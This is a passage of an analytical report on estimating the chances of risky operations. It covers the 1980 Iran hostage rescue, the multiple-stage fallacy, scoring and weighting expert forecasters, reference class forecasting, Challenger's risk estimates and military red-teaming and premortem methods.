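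On the night, only five usable helicopters reached Desert One, and the commander called off the mission with President Carter's agreement. The Joint Chiefs had six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, none of whom had worked on the plan, review the mission. The public version of their findings is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The planners had analysed 18 months of reliability data from the whole fleet of this type of helicopter, and the results seemed to support eight as an acceptable number. Holloway's group concluded that planners free of other constraints would probably have asked for at least ten under the rules for combat, eleven in the most likely case, and up to twelve if they relied on peacetime data.

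The group acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, and wrote that an investigation after a failure is almost bound to find data showing that eight was too few. Ed Seiffert, one of the pilots, was harsher. He told the Department of Defense 45 years later that the planners had not allowed for the helicopters' reliability, and that on any six-hour flight there was a 40 per cent chance of something breaking or going wrong. If every such fault had put a helicopter out of action, p would have been 0.6, and the chance of having at least six of the eight left would have been only 0.32. But many faults do not stop a flight, so 0.6 is probably too low.

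What counts as a failure also depends on the crew. About two hours into the flight, one crew got a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade, landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the helicopter, in line with normal procedure. Holloway's group found that nobody had discovered such a crack in this model in 38,216 flying hours. The procedure had a reason, since related models had suffered 31 cracks and three crashes. But the Air Force let crews of those models fly for up to five more hours at moderate speed after a warning. Similar warnings had come up in training, and if someone had investigated them and briefed the crews, p might have been higher with the same helicopters.

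### How dust affected every helicopter

About three hours after take-off the helicopters flew into a cloud of suspended dust, and later into a second, denser one. The pilots could not see to navigate, and the formation broke up. In the second cloud one helicopter lost several instruments and turned back, about 25 minutes short of clear air. A third helicopter reached Desert One with a failed hydraulic pump that nobody could repair there. The dust contributed to the loss of the helicopter that turned back, though it may have had nothing to do with the pump or the blade warning. The six helicopters that arrived were 50 to 85 minutes late. Holloway's group thought that even with six working helicopters, the delay could well have endangered the next stage, which had to happen in darkness.

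The dust was a common cause, a single event that makes several parts of a plan fail together. The calculation above leaves out such events. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of dust is one in four, and that each helicopter has a 0.9 chance of arriving usable in clear air but only 0.5 in dust. The average chance per helicopter is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. An analyst who knew only that average and assumed independence would get the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the results when all the helicopters meet the same weather.

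| Helicopters sent | Chance of at least six, if failures are independent | Chance of at least six, with shared dust |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.996 | 0.90 |

Assuming that helicopters fail independently understates the chance of a shortage slightly when eight are sent (20 per cent instead of 24) and greatly when ten are sent (3 per cent instead of 16). The assumption therefore exaggerates the benefit of sending two more. Spare helicopters protect well against a fault in one helicopter, such as a leaking pump, but much less against weather that affects them all.

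It can be better to deal with the common cause directly. Holloway's group suggested sending a transport plane ahead to check the weather, or having the transports, which were far better equipped to navigate, lead the helicopters in. The group thought that with a transport leading, the helicopter that turned back would most likely have reached Desert One and the mission could have continued. American planes had led helicopters this way in the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam.

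The planners' weather team had a table showing how often dust occurred, by place and month, which went into the written weather annex. But the forecasters had no direct contact with the pilots, who got their weather information through an intelligence officer and said nobody had told them about dust. A leader who doesn't know the subject can still ask what single event would disable several helicopters at once, and whether the pilots know about it.

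### Secrecy and the missing review

The planners kept the forecasters and the pilots apart to keep the raid secret. If the captors learned of it, they could move or kill the hostages, so nearly every step depended on surprise. But secrecy also made several steps less likely to succeed at once. The pilot who turned back said he would probably have continued if he had known that the weather at Desert One was clear. The crew of the lead transport plane knew, but under strict radio rules nobody passed the information on.

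Secrecy also made it less likely that anyone would notice such problems beforehand. Early on, the planners considered having a few people with special operations experience review the plan as it developed, but decided against it. As a result, Holloway's group found, the planners largely reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs heard three briefings, but without their usual staff to examine the details. As far as the group could tell, nobody ever wrote out a complete final plan for them to study.

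The whole force never rehearsed together either. The units practised each segment, and in mid-April two transport planes and four helicopters tested refuelling in the desert. Desert One itself was more crowded than the test, and it was dark and extremely noisy. Some helicopter pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders. The commander had avoided a full rehearsal mainly because a large exercise might have attracted attention, but also because the plan kept changing.

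William Odom, an officer on the National Security Council staff, was blunter in *Comments on the Holloway Special Operations Review Group*, written for his superior, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom had sat in on one of the Chiefs' briefings and wondered "how they could know what they pretended to know about feasibilities". He added that no truly competent air staff had examined the number of helicopters. Odom wrote this after the failure, when it was easier to have such doubts, but he also accepted some of the blame for encouraging Brzezinski to have confidence in the operation after seeing too little of the rehearsals himself.

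The planners had reason to be cautious, because a change that strengthens one step can weaken another. More helicopters might have made discovery more likely. If p is 0.75, going from eight to ten raises the chance of having enough from 0.68 to 0.92, which is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of staying undetected by more than about a quarter of its value. If p is 0.9, the gain is so small that a reduction of 4 per cent would cancel it, so planners who believed that figure could reasonably refuse the extra helicopters. Holloway's group called secrecy its most controversial issue and acknowledged that the mission had stayed secret, but thought the planners could have made most of its suggested changes without revealing the mission.

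The group also warned that no single act or omission had caused the failure, and that even all of its alternatives together could not have guaranteed success. For example, if the other six steps each have a 0.95 chance of success, raising the helicopter step's chance from 0.68 to 0.92 raises the whole plan's chance from 0.50 to 0.68, so the plan would still fail about one time in three.

Holloway's officers nevertheless judged the operation feasible, its overall probability of success "good" and the decision to launch it justified. They gave no number, and they wrote that estimating the chances of the parts that never took place, the storming of the embassy and the escape, was essentially conjecture. It is hard to see how they could then be confident about the whole operation. Their evidence about helicopters and weather is much stronger than their evidence that the operation was feasible.

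A list of steps to success also leaves out what happens if a plan stops partway. Eight men died at Desert One after the mission had been abandoned, when a helicopter moving to make room for another struck a transport plane full of fuel. A failure inside the embassy might have done more harm. The loss L in the threshold formula should therefore be an average of the losses at each point where the plan might fail, weighted by how likely the plan is to fail there.

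### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, thinks people should avoid this method entirely. His main example, in the online entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent (0.5⁶). By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

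A low forecast in August may still have been reasonable, since Trump's victory surprised many people. Yudkowsky, who calls the method "a doomed methodology", complains that it can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen. People tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the product. A sceptic who divides a raid into 20 steps and gives each a generous-sounding 0.9 will put its chance of success at 12 per cent. The method therefore encourages what this report calls false rejection.

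The multiplication itself is sound. If the conditional probabilities are right, so is their product, however many there are. The danger is that people will supply the wrong numbers, and one common way to do so is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had told them nothing. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a raid stays secret. If it does, each of three steps has a 0.95 chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.2 chance. Taken alone, each step has a chance of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, and multiplying three of these gives 0.51. But if the first step succeeds, the secret has probably held, so the second is now more likely to succeed, and the third more likely still. The correct calculation is

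0.80 × 0.913 × 0.942 ≈ 0.69.

If a prime minister required a two-thirds chance of success, the mistake would change the decision from yes to no. A common cause therefore makes spare helicopters less useful than they seem, but where every step must succeed, it makes complete success more likely than the separate chances suggest. In *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Van Gelder (2016) thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people fail to multiply at all. Outside textbooks, success at one stage is often a sign that the next will succeed too.

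Conditional estimates are difficult even for people who know they need them. The *Multiple stage fallacy* entry suggests that imagining an unexpected success changes our minds less than seeing one does. It may help to describe the situation fully before asking for a number, as in "the team is at the embassy wall, nobody has seen it, and all the agents turned up" rather than "given steps 1 to 4".

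Another error is to treat an optional stage as necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. At step 6 of the rescue plan, the helicopters could use either the embassy compound or the stadium. If the compound has a 0.8 chance of being usable, and the stadium has a 0.7 chance when the compound is not, the step's chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. An analyst who assumed the helicopters had to use the compound would underestimate it at 0.8.

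Planners can also overstate a plan's chances by listing alternatives, as the online post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If five routes out of the city each have a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83 per cent only if the routes are independent. They may not be, because a single roadblock order could close them all.

It also helps to compare the product with an estimate for the whole plan, preferably from someone who has not seen the list of steps. The two will often disagree. *The Probabilities of Unique Events* reports an experiment in which 39 people estimated the chances of single events and of pairs of them, and gave inconsistent answers on 56 per cent of trials. An inconsistency shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. The doctors whom Arkes and colleagues surveyed overestimated the chance of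 the whole, while Yudkowsky's sceptic underestimates the chances of the parts, so averaging the two estimates is a poor remedy. The prime minister should instead ask the officer to explain the gap. If he gives step 1 a 0.9 chance, then divides it into three parts and gives each part 0.9, the product is only 0.73. Either step 1 is riskier than he thought, or he gives 0.9 to anything he thinks will probably be fine.

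These checks answer most of Yudkowsky's objection when the steps are physically necessary, as they largely were in Iran. The assault team could not reach Tehran without helicopters, whereas Silver's stages were partly his own way of dividing up an election campaign. The objection still matters when a critic has drawn up the list, because a critic can always add another step, just as a planner can leave one out. An overall estimate is a better check on both if it is based on how often similar operations have succeeded rather than on another person's impression.

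## Checking the record of the experts and of similar undertakings

A prime minister who knows nothing about doors or helicopters can still check an officer's estimate by looking at how the officer's earlier estimates turned out and how often similar operations succeed.

### Scoring the experts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of an officer's past forecasts by averaging (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 if the operation succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. Suppose three officers each estimated the chances of the same 20 operations, of which 12 succeeded. The first said 60 per cent every time. The second said 90 per cent for ten operations, nine of which succeeded, and 30 per cent for the other ten, three of which succeeded. The third said 90 per cent every time. Their scores are 0.24, 0.15 and 0.33.

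The first two officers are equally well calibrated, but the second is much more useful because she could tell good plans from bad ones. The third did worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The comparison is fair only because all three judged the same operations, since an officer who forecasts only easy ones will score well without much skill.

A Brier score is less informative without other forecasters' scores to compare it with. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of a forecaster who says that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. She scores 0.25 per toss whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time, so her score alone cannot show that the coin has two heads. A second forecaster who gave heads a 100 per cent chance would get a perfect score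 of zero on the two-headed coin, and comparing the two scores would show that the first forecast was poor.

Few officers have a record of 20 scored forecasts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model that doesn't need such a record because it tests the experts with seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Before a raid, the prime minister's staff might ask how many minutes soldiers took to break through a steel door in each of ten past exercises.

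Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. For each question the expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true answer lies below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 95 per cent chance that it lies below the highest. The three values create four intervals, with probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst finds the share s of the true answers that fell in each interval and calculates

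2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where N is the number of questions. The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose two invented experts each answer ten questions. For the cautious expert, 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four intervals. The formula gives 0.89, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.83 in a standard statistical table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). For the confident expert, the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers lie outside a range that should have held nine. Her calibration score is about 0.002.

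With so few questions, an expert can do fairly well by giving uselessly wide ranges. If all ten true values fall between her lowest and highest values, five on each side of her middle one, she still scores 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst chooses a background range wide enough to cover every expert's values, finds the share rᵢ of that range in each of an expert's intervals, and calculates Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ). This formula assumes that all values in the background range are equally likely. If the range runs from 0 to 100 minutes, a cautious expert who answers 25, 50 and 75 scores 0.37, and a confident expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's information score over all the questions.

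An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. If both experts give ranges like these throughout, the cautious one gets 0.83 × 0.37 ≈ 0.31 and the confident one about 0.002, so the cautious one has more than 99 per cent of the total weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probabilities for the question that matters. He chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Some cut-off is needed so that, in the long run, experts score best by stating what they really believe.

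### Does weighting the experts work?

Experts' performance on these tests varies widely. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. Each study had 4 to 21 experts, and the subjects included volcanoes, air traffic control and invasive fish.

In 32 of the 33 studies, the weighted combination scored better than a simple average of the experts. That comparison favours the weighted combination, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. The 2017 paper therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights with about 80 per cent of the seed questions, testing them on the rest, and repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand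 if the two methods were equally good.

But the advantage shrank, and it came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted combination was about twice as informative as the simple average, but its calibration score was only about three quarters as high. A leader who mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might reasonably prefer the simple average. In one study, of surgical procedures, weighting did worse no matter how the analysts split the questions.

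Critics had found less favourable results. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method performs on fresh questions, removed one question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant one when they extended the sample to 40.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of heads, another gives it 0.2, and it lands heads exactly half the time. If weights are proportional to how well each expert's forecast fits the tosses, the experts get equal weight and the combined forecast is 0.5. Removing one tail makes the first expert's forecast fit the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, so the combined forecast rises to 0.68 for heads and gives the missing tail only 0.32. Removing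 a head causes the opposite error, so weighting looks bad whichever toss is removed. This is a fair point, but Cooke invented the model and has an interest in the answer. Colson and Cooke also found that different researchers' programs gave inconsistent results on the same data.

There is stronger evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Within each panel, they repeatedly shuffled the answers among the experts at random. If the experts' scores differed only by luck, shuffling would make little difference, but the real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than luck could explain.

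Two of the substitutes for a track record that Goldman discusses also did poorly in these tests. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting is not correlated with citations or status. In a study of 40 panels, *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with the others about the likely range tended to be the better ones in panels that were accurate as a whole, and the worse ones in panels that were not. A leader who doesn't know whether her panel is accurate can therefore learn little from its agreement.

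Seed questions help only if they resemble the real question. An officer may know exactly how long it takes to breach a door without knowing whether the hostages are still behind it.

### How often do such things succeed?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long the book would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, but it took eight. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years, but he had not used it.

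Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's first method the inside view, because it starts from the details of the project. The outside view starts from a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the present one to show how often such projects succeed. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class, finds the distribution of its members' outcomes, and decides where the new project belongs in it.

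In 2002, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine out of ten had cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28 per cent across all projects and 45 per cent for railways. Britain's transport ministry began to use such figures in 2004. A rail planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget had to add 40 per cent to the estimate, and one who wanted an 80 per cent chance had to add 57 per cent.

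Reference class forecasting was used early on for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated £255 million and added a quarter for contingencies, making about £320 million. The reference class forecast was that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80 per cent chance. The line that opened in 2014 cost about £776 million. It followed a different plan, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even forecasts based on the outside view can be too low. In a broader test, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used records of real projects and found that reference class forecasts of cost and time were more accurate than those from two standard project management methods.

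Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers, object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early budgets, set before anyone has settled what to build. Measuring from a later budget gives smaller overruns. A leader using such figures should check that the estimate she has been given was made at the same stage as the ones in the record.

Choosing the class is harder, because every undertaking belongs to many classes. Suppose that 30 of 40 recorded hostage rescues succeeded, but only 2 of the 5 in hostile foreign cities. The prime minister's raid then has a 75 per cent chance of success based on the broad class and a 40 per cent chance based on the narrow one, and her threshold of two thirds lies between them. The narrow class resembles her raid more closely, but it contains only five cases.

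A common compromise is to count the broad rate as some number of extra cases. If it counts as 10 cases, the estimate is (2 + 7.5)/(5 + 10), or 63 per cent, and she should refuse the raid. If it counts as 20, the estimate is (2 + 15)/(5 + 20), or 68 per cent, and she should approve it. No formula determines which number to use. She can at least ask someone outside the planning team to choose the classes before looking up the results, so that nobody picks a class to get the answer he wants. If every reasonable class gives an estimate on the same side of her threshold, she does not need to choose between them.

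### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, describes a disagreement over the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

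Anyone could have compared these numbers with the record of earlier rockets, as Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, did for the solid-fuel boosters. Of nearly 2,900 past flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman left out the early flights of new designs and thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care might bring the rate to a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk.

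NASA's managers rejected this reference class because its rockets had carried no people. Engineers do take more care when lives are at stake, but that care would have had to make the boosters about two thousand times safer than ordinary rockets to lower the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000. Feynman also noticed that the managers rejected the historical failure rate but relied on history themselves when they cited the "high degree of mission success" in crewed flight.

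Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a more direct refusal to use the record. An early safety study found that such boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, and NASA then "decided to assume a failure probability of 1 in 1,000". Air Force reviewers complained that the study had gathered data and then disregarded it.

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss before Challenger could not settle how risky it was. If the true risk of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of such a run was 79 per cent, and even at 1 in 25 it was 38 per cent. The flights that had nearly gone wrong were better evidence. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered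 that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood what was happening. A leader reading a record of successes should ask how many of them went as planned.

The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and was lost twice, a rate of 1 in 67.5. The second loss came in 2003, when Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 per cent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

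The engineers were therefore far closer than the managers, but they were probably too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to estimate what the risk had been at each stage. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a newspaper's account of the same work, which put the risk at 1 in 10 on the flights leading up to Challenger and 1 in 90 by 2011. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights. It fell mainly after the two accidents, when engineers knew what to fix.

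The record of one loss in the first 25 flights does not contradict a risk of 1 in 10. That risk implies two or three losses, but the chance of one or none would have been about 27 per cent. The estimate is also close to the failure rate for a very broad reference class. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide from 1957 to 1999, or 1 in 11. Some of this agreement is luck, because that class mixes new rockets with mature ones and a failed launch does not necessarily kill a crew. The Space Review's *First flight facts* warns against applying the record of first flights in the early space age to modern rockets.

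How much the choice of class matters depends on the decision. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 50 times as bad as a successful flight is good, NASA should fly only when the risk is below 1 in 51. The engineers' figure is below that limit, but Hamlin's is not. If the loss is 1,000 times as bad, the risk must be below 1 in 1,001, and only the managers' figure is that low.

### What a good record can't prove

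Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows the subject. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A simplified version of a proof that Foster published the following year shows how. The forecaster may announce 0, 10, 20 per cent and so on. For each value, she tallies how many more rainy days have followed it than it implied. If a tally is zero, she announces that value. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher, because it can't rain less than 0 per cent of the time or more than 100. She tosses a coin to choose between them.

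Say the tally is +2 at 30 per cent and −2 at 40 per cent, and she tosses a coin to choose which of the two to announce. If it rains tomorrow, the first tally worsens to 2.7 or the second improves to −1.4. If it stays dry, the first improves to 1.7 or the second worsens to −2.4. The gains and losses nearly cancel in both cases, so her errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts, apart from a remainder no larger than the gap between neighbouring values. When the tallies differ in size, she uses a weighted coin. She needs the coin because, if she followed a fixed rule, a malicious weather-maker could send rain whenever she announced less than 50 per cent and sunshine whenever she announced more.

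A cleverer test of a single forecaster may not help. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008), by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni, covers every test that rarely fails someone who knows the true probabilities and that bases any verdict of failure only on the outcomes and forecasts up to the date of the verdict. It proves that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with high probability by choosing her forecasts at random in the right way. The proof treats the test as a game against nature, in which nature picks the process that generates the outcomes. The true forecasts would rarely fail, whichever process nature picks. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such games, then implies that one random mixture of forecasts does nearly as well against every process.

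The result changes when experts are compared with each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008) proposed a test that compares two forecasters by which one gave the higher probability to what happened. Suppose A repeatedly says 80 per cent where B says 50, and the event happens 16 times in 20. Dividing A's probability for each outcome by B's gives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the event happens and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it doesn't. Multiplied over all 20 cases, the ratio is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1 in A's favour. Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that if one forecaster knows the true probabilities, a test of this kind will very probably identify which one, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

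Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart (2008) check each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. On the days when expert A says 80 per cent and expert B says 50, the event cannot happen both 80 and 50 per cent of the time, so at least one of them must be wrong. An expert who knows the true process passes however the others behave, while one who doesn't will fail for all but a "small" set of possible processes, where "small" is a technical term that does not mean improbable.

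These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The impossibility results concern a forecaster who knows the test in advance and can choose her forecasts at random. Foster and Vohra's result also requires a very long run of forecasts, with each outcome known before the next forecast is made. The comparative tests are guaranteed to identify an informed expert only if there is one. If neither officer knows the true chances, the winner may just be the less ignorant of the two. A general is unlikely to present random numbers as estimates of a raid's chances, and he would make too few estimates for this strategy to work.

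Good calibration is weak evidence of knowledge unless the expert has also outperformed a competing forecast. The prime minister should have two or more people forecast the same events separately and in advance, and should include a simple baseline such as the success rate of the reference class. An officer whose forecasts are no more accurate than that rate over many operations has given her no reason to prefer his estimate to it. A bad record is easier to interpret, because someone who knew the probabilities would seldom have one.

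### When there is no close precedent

Some actions have no close precedent, but their parts may still have records. Nobody had rescued hostages from Tehran before 1980, yet planners had 18 months of reliability data on the helicopters.

A leader can also use the record of similar estimates. Benjamin and colleagues compared the risks analysts knew about when a new system went into use with the risks that later emerged. The total was about 3 times the known risk for the American Atlas rocket and about 10 times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. For the Delta rocket the two were about equal, because its designers had started from the older Thor rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. In nuclear power, the rate of core-melt accidents has been about 4 times what a pioneering American study predicted.

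Suppose engineers say that a new system has a 2 per cent chance of failing, counting every fault they can think of. Multiplying by 3 and by 10 gives a 6 to 20 per cent chance of failure, or an 80 to 94 per cent chance of success. The multipliers come from rockets, and applying them elsewhere is a guess, but it is probably a better guess than assuming that the engineers have thought of everything. If the leader requires a two-thirds chance of success, she can act, because the whole range is above that. If she requires 90 per cent, which falls inside the range, she needs evidence about this particular system.

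## Organised challenge: red teams, devil's advocates and premortems

Multiplying the known risk by 3 or 10 makes some allowance for faults that nobody has thought of, but the leader still doesn't know what they are. Having people argue against the plan can reveal some of them before the leader acts. The methods range from an hour's work by the planners themselves to a months-long contest between two teams.

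### What planners can do for themselves

The least demanding method is the key assumptions check. In the UK Ministry of Defence's version, someone reads a written description of the plan and marks everything the planners have taken for granted. Some assumptions are stated openly, while others are implicit in phrases such as "typically", "experience has shown" and "would have to be". The checker then asks how valid each assumption is and what happens to the plan if it is false. In a longer version, red teams also ask what evidence supports the assumption, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what could make it fail. Finally, they rate each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. The planners must re-examine the unsupported ones and adjust the plan.

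Suppose the planners of the prime minister's hostage raid write that the captors typically sleep between two and five in the morning. The checker marks "typically", asks for the evidence, and learns that one informant watched the house for a week. The assumption gets a caveat, and someone has to keep watching the house until the raid, or the check achieves little. An essay from the Australian Command and Staff College, published by The Forge (2023), criticises Australia's joint planning manual for mentioning assumptions 62 times but dealing with how to identify and list them rather than how to test them.

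A devil's advocate argues that the plan will fail and explains why. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends choosing a member of the planning team who had little to do with the plan, and rotating the role. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012) from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's former red team school, sets a more demanding task. The advocate tries to prove the opposite of the stated position, first by reinterpreting the planners' evidence and then by looking for new evidence, and also attacks the planners' reasons one by one.

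A devil's advocate objects to good and bad plans alike, so a leader learns nothing from an objection alone and has to consider whether the planners can answer it.

In a premortem, a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, the planners assume that the plan has already failed and explain how. Klein has each person write down reasons privately before anyone speaks, which lets a junior officer voice a doubt without seeming disloyal. The UK Ministry of Defence adds a procedure for tracing the causes. The group defines what failure looks like, lists perhaps two to six immediate causes, and asks what would have caused each one. It works backwards until it reaches an action or decision in the plan, because the planners can change that.

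For the raid, failure might mean that the captors shot the hostages before the soldiers reached them. The captors had time because the helicopter had woken them, and it woke them because the plan had it land 300 metres away. The group has now traced the failure to a decision in the plan, and can consider the drawbacks of landing two kilometres away instead.

### Red teams and rival teams

The UK Ministry of Defence says a red team needs a sponsor who sets the question and the scope, gives the team the authority it needs, and is prepared to act on the findings. The ministry suggests forming a team for each project, with four to eight members and ideally six. Some should be experts who can examine the technical parts of the plan, and others good analytical thinkers who don't know the subject. The team reports to the sponsor in writing, in person or both, and the planners usually see the findings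 too.

American guidance puts more stress on separation. *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff's Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 (May 2016), which states that red teams should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. Even when both groups study the same problem, different officials should approve their work, so that the same institutional pressures don't shape both. This is a practical way to get the independence that Goldman thought necessary before a second expert's agreement could count for much.

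But a red team can be too separate from the rest of the staff. Ronald Rega, a Marine Corps major who had spent three years on red teams, studied five arrangements for them in *MEB and MEB Red Teams; Required Conditions and Placement Options* (2013). He argues that the organisation needs a process for using the team's findings, and that the team needs constant contact with the rest of the staff and enough independence to avoid being "captured" by the bureaucracy. The last two conditions conflict, because planners tell little to a team they never meet, but a team that works beside them every day may come to share their assumptions.

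Somebody must also decide what happens when the planners disagree with the red team. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies told its graduates to stay in the background and comment quietly. But if the staff dismissed a point critical to the mission, the red team was to tell them that the commander would have to resolve it.

The same school taught a method called Team A/Team B for disputes that have already divided the experts. Each team builds the best case it can for one view, setting out its assumptions, evidence and logic, and noting what missing information would strengthen it. The teams then present their cases, question each other and reply in front of an independent "jury of peers". The jury weighs the arguments and recommends what to investigate next. The leader can also hear the cases and judge for herself, but she will face Goldman's problem that a practised debater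 can sound like someone who knows more.

### What the experiments measured

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory research on devil's advocates in a 1990 meta-analysis. On average, people who heard an expert's recommendation and a critique of it did better than people who heard only the recommendation. The results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which a second party argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

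Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking in 1986. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations and examined their assumptions better, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. A leader who orders a challenge may therefore get a better plan but a less satisfied team. Experiments of this kind usually give students an invented business problem and have judges rate the answers. Nobody carries out the recommendations, so their real results are unknown.

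In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues had one member of a group argue against the majority. This person either seemed to believe the argument or had been assigned to play devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of three variations of the devil's advocate did. In a related study, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think up more support for the view they already held.

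This counts against the common advice to rotate the role of devil's advocate and to make analysts argue for the side they do not believe. A prime minister would probably do better to find an officer who really doubts the raid. Such officers often keep quiet. The UK Ministry of Defence cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers. Three quarters of them gave the group's wrong answer at least once in 12 trials. The ministry recommends that everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, and that the most senior people speak last.

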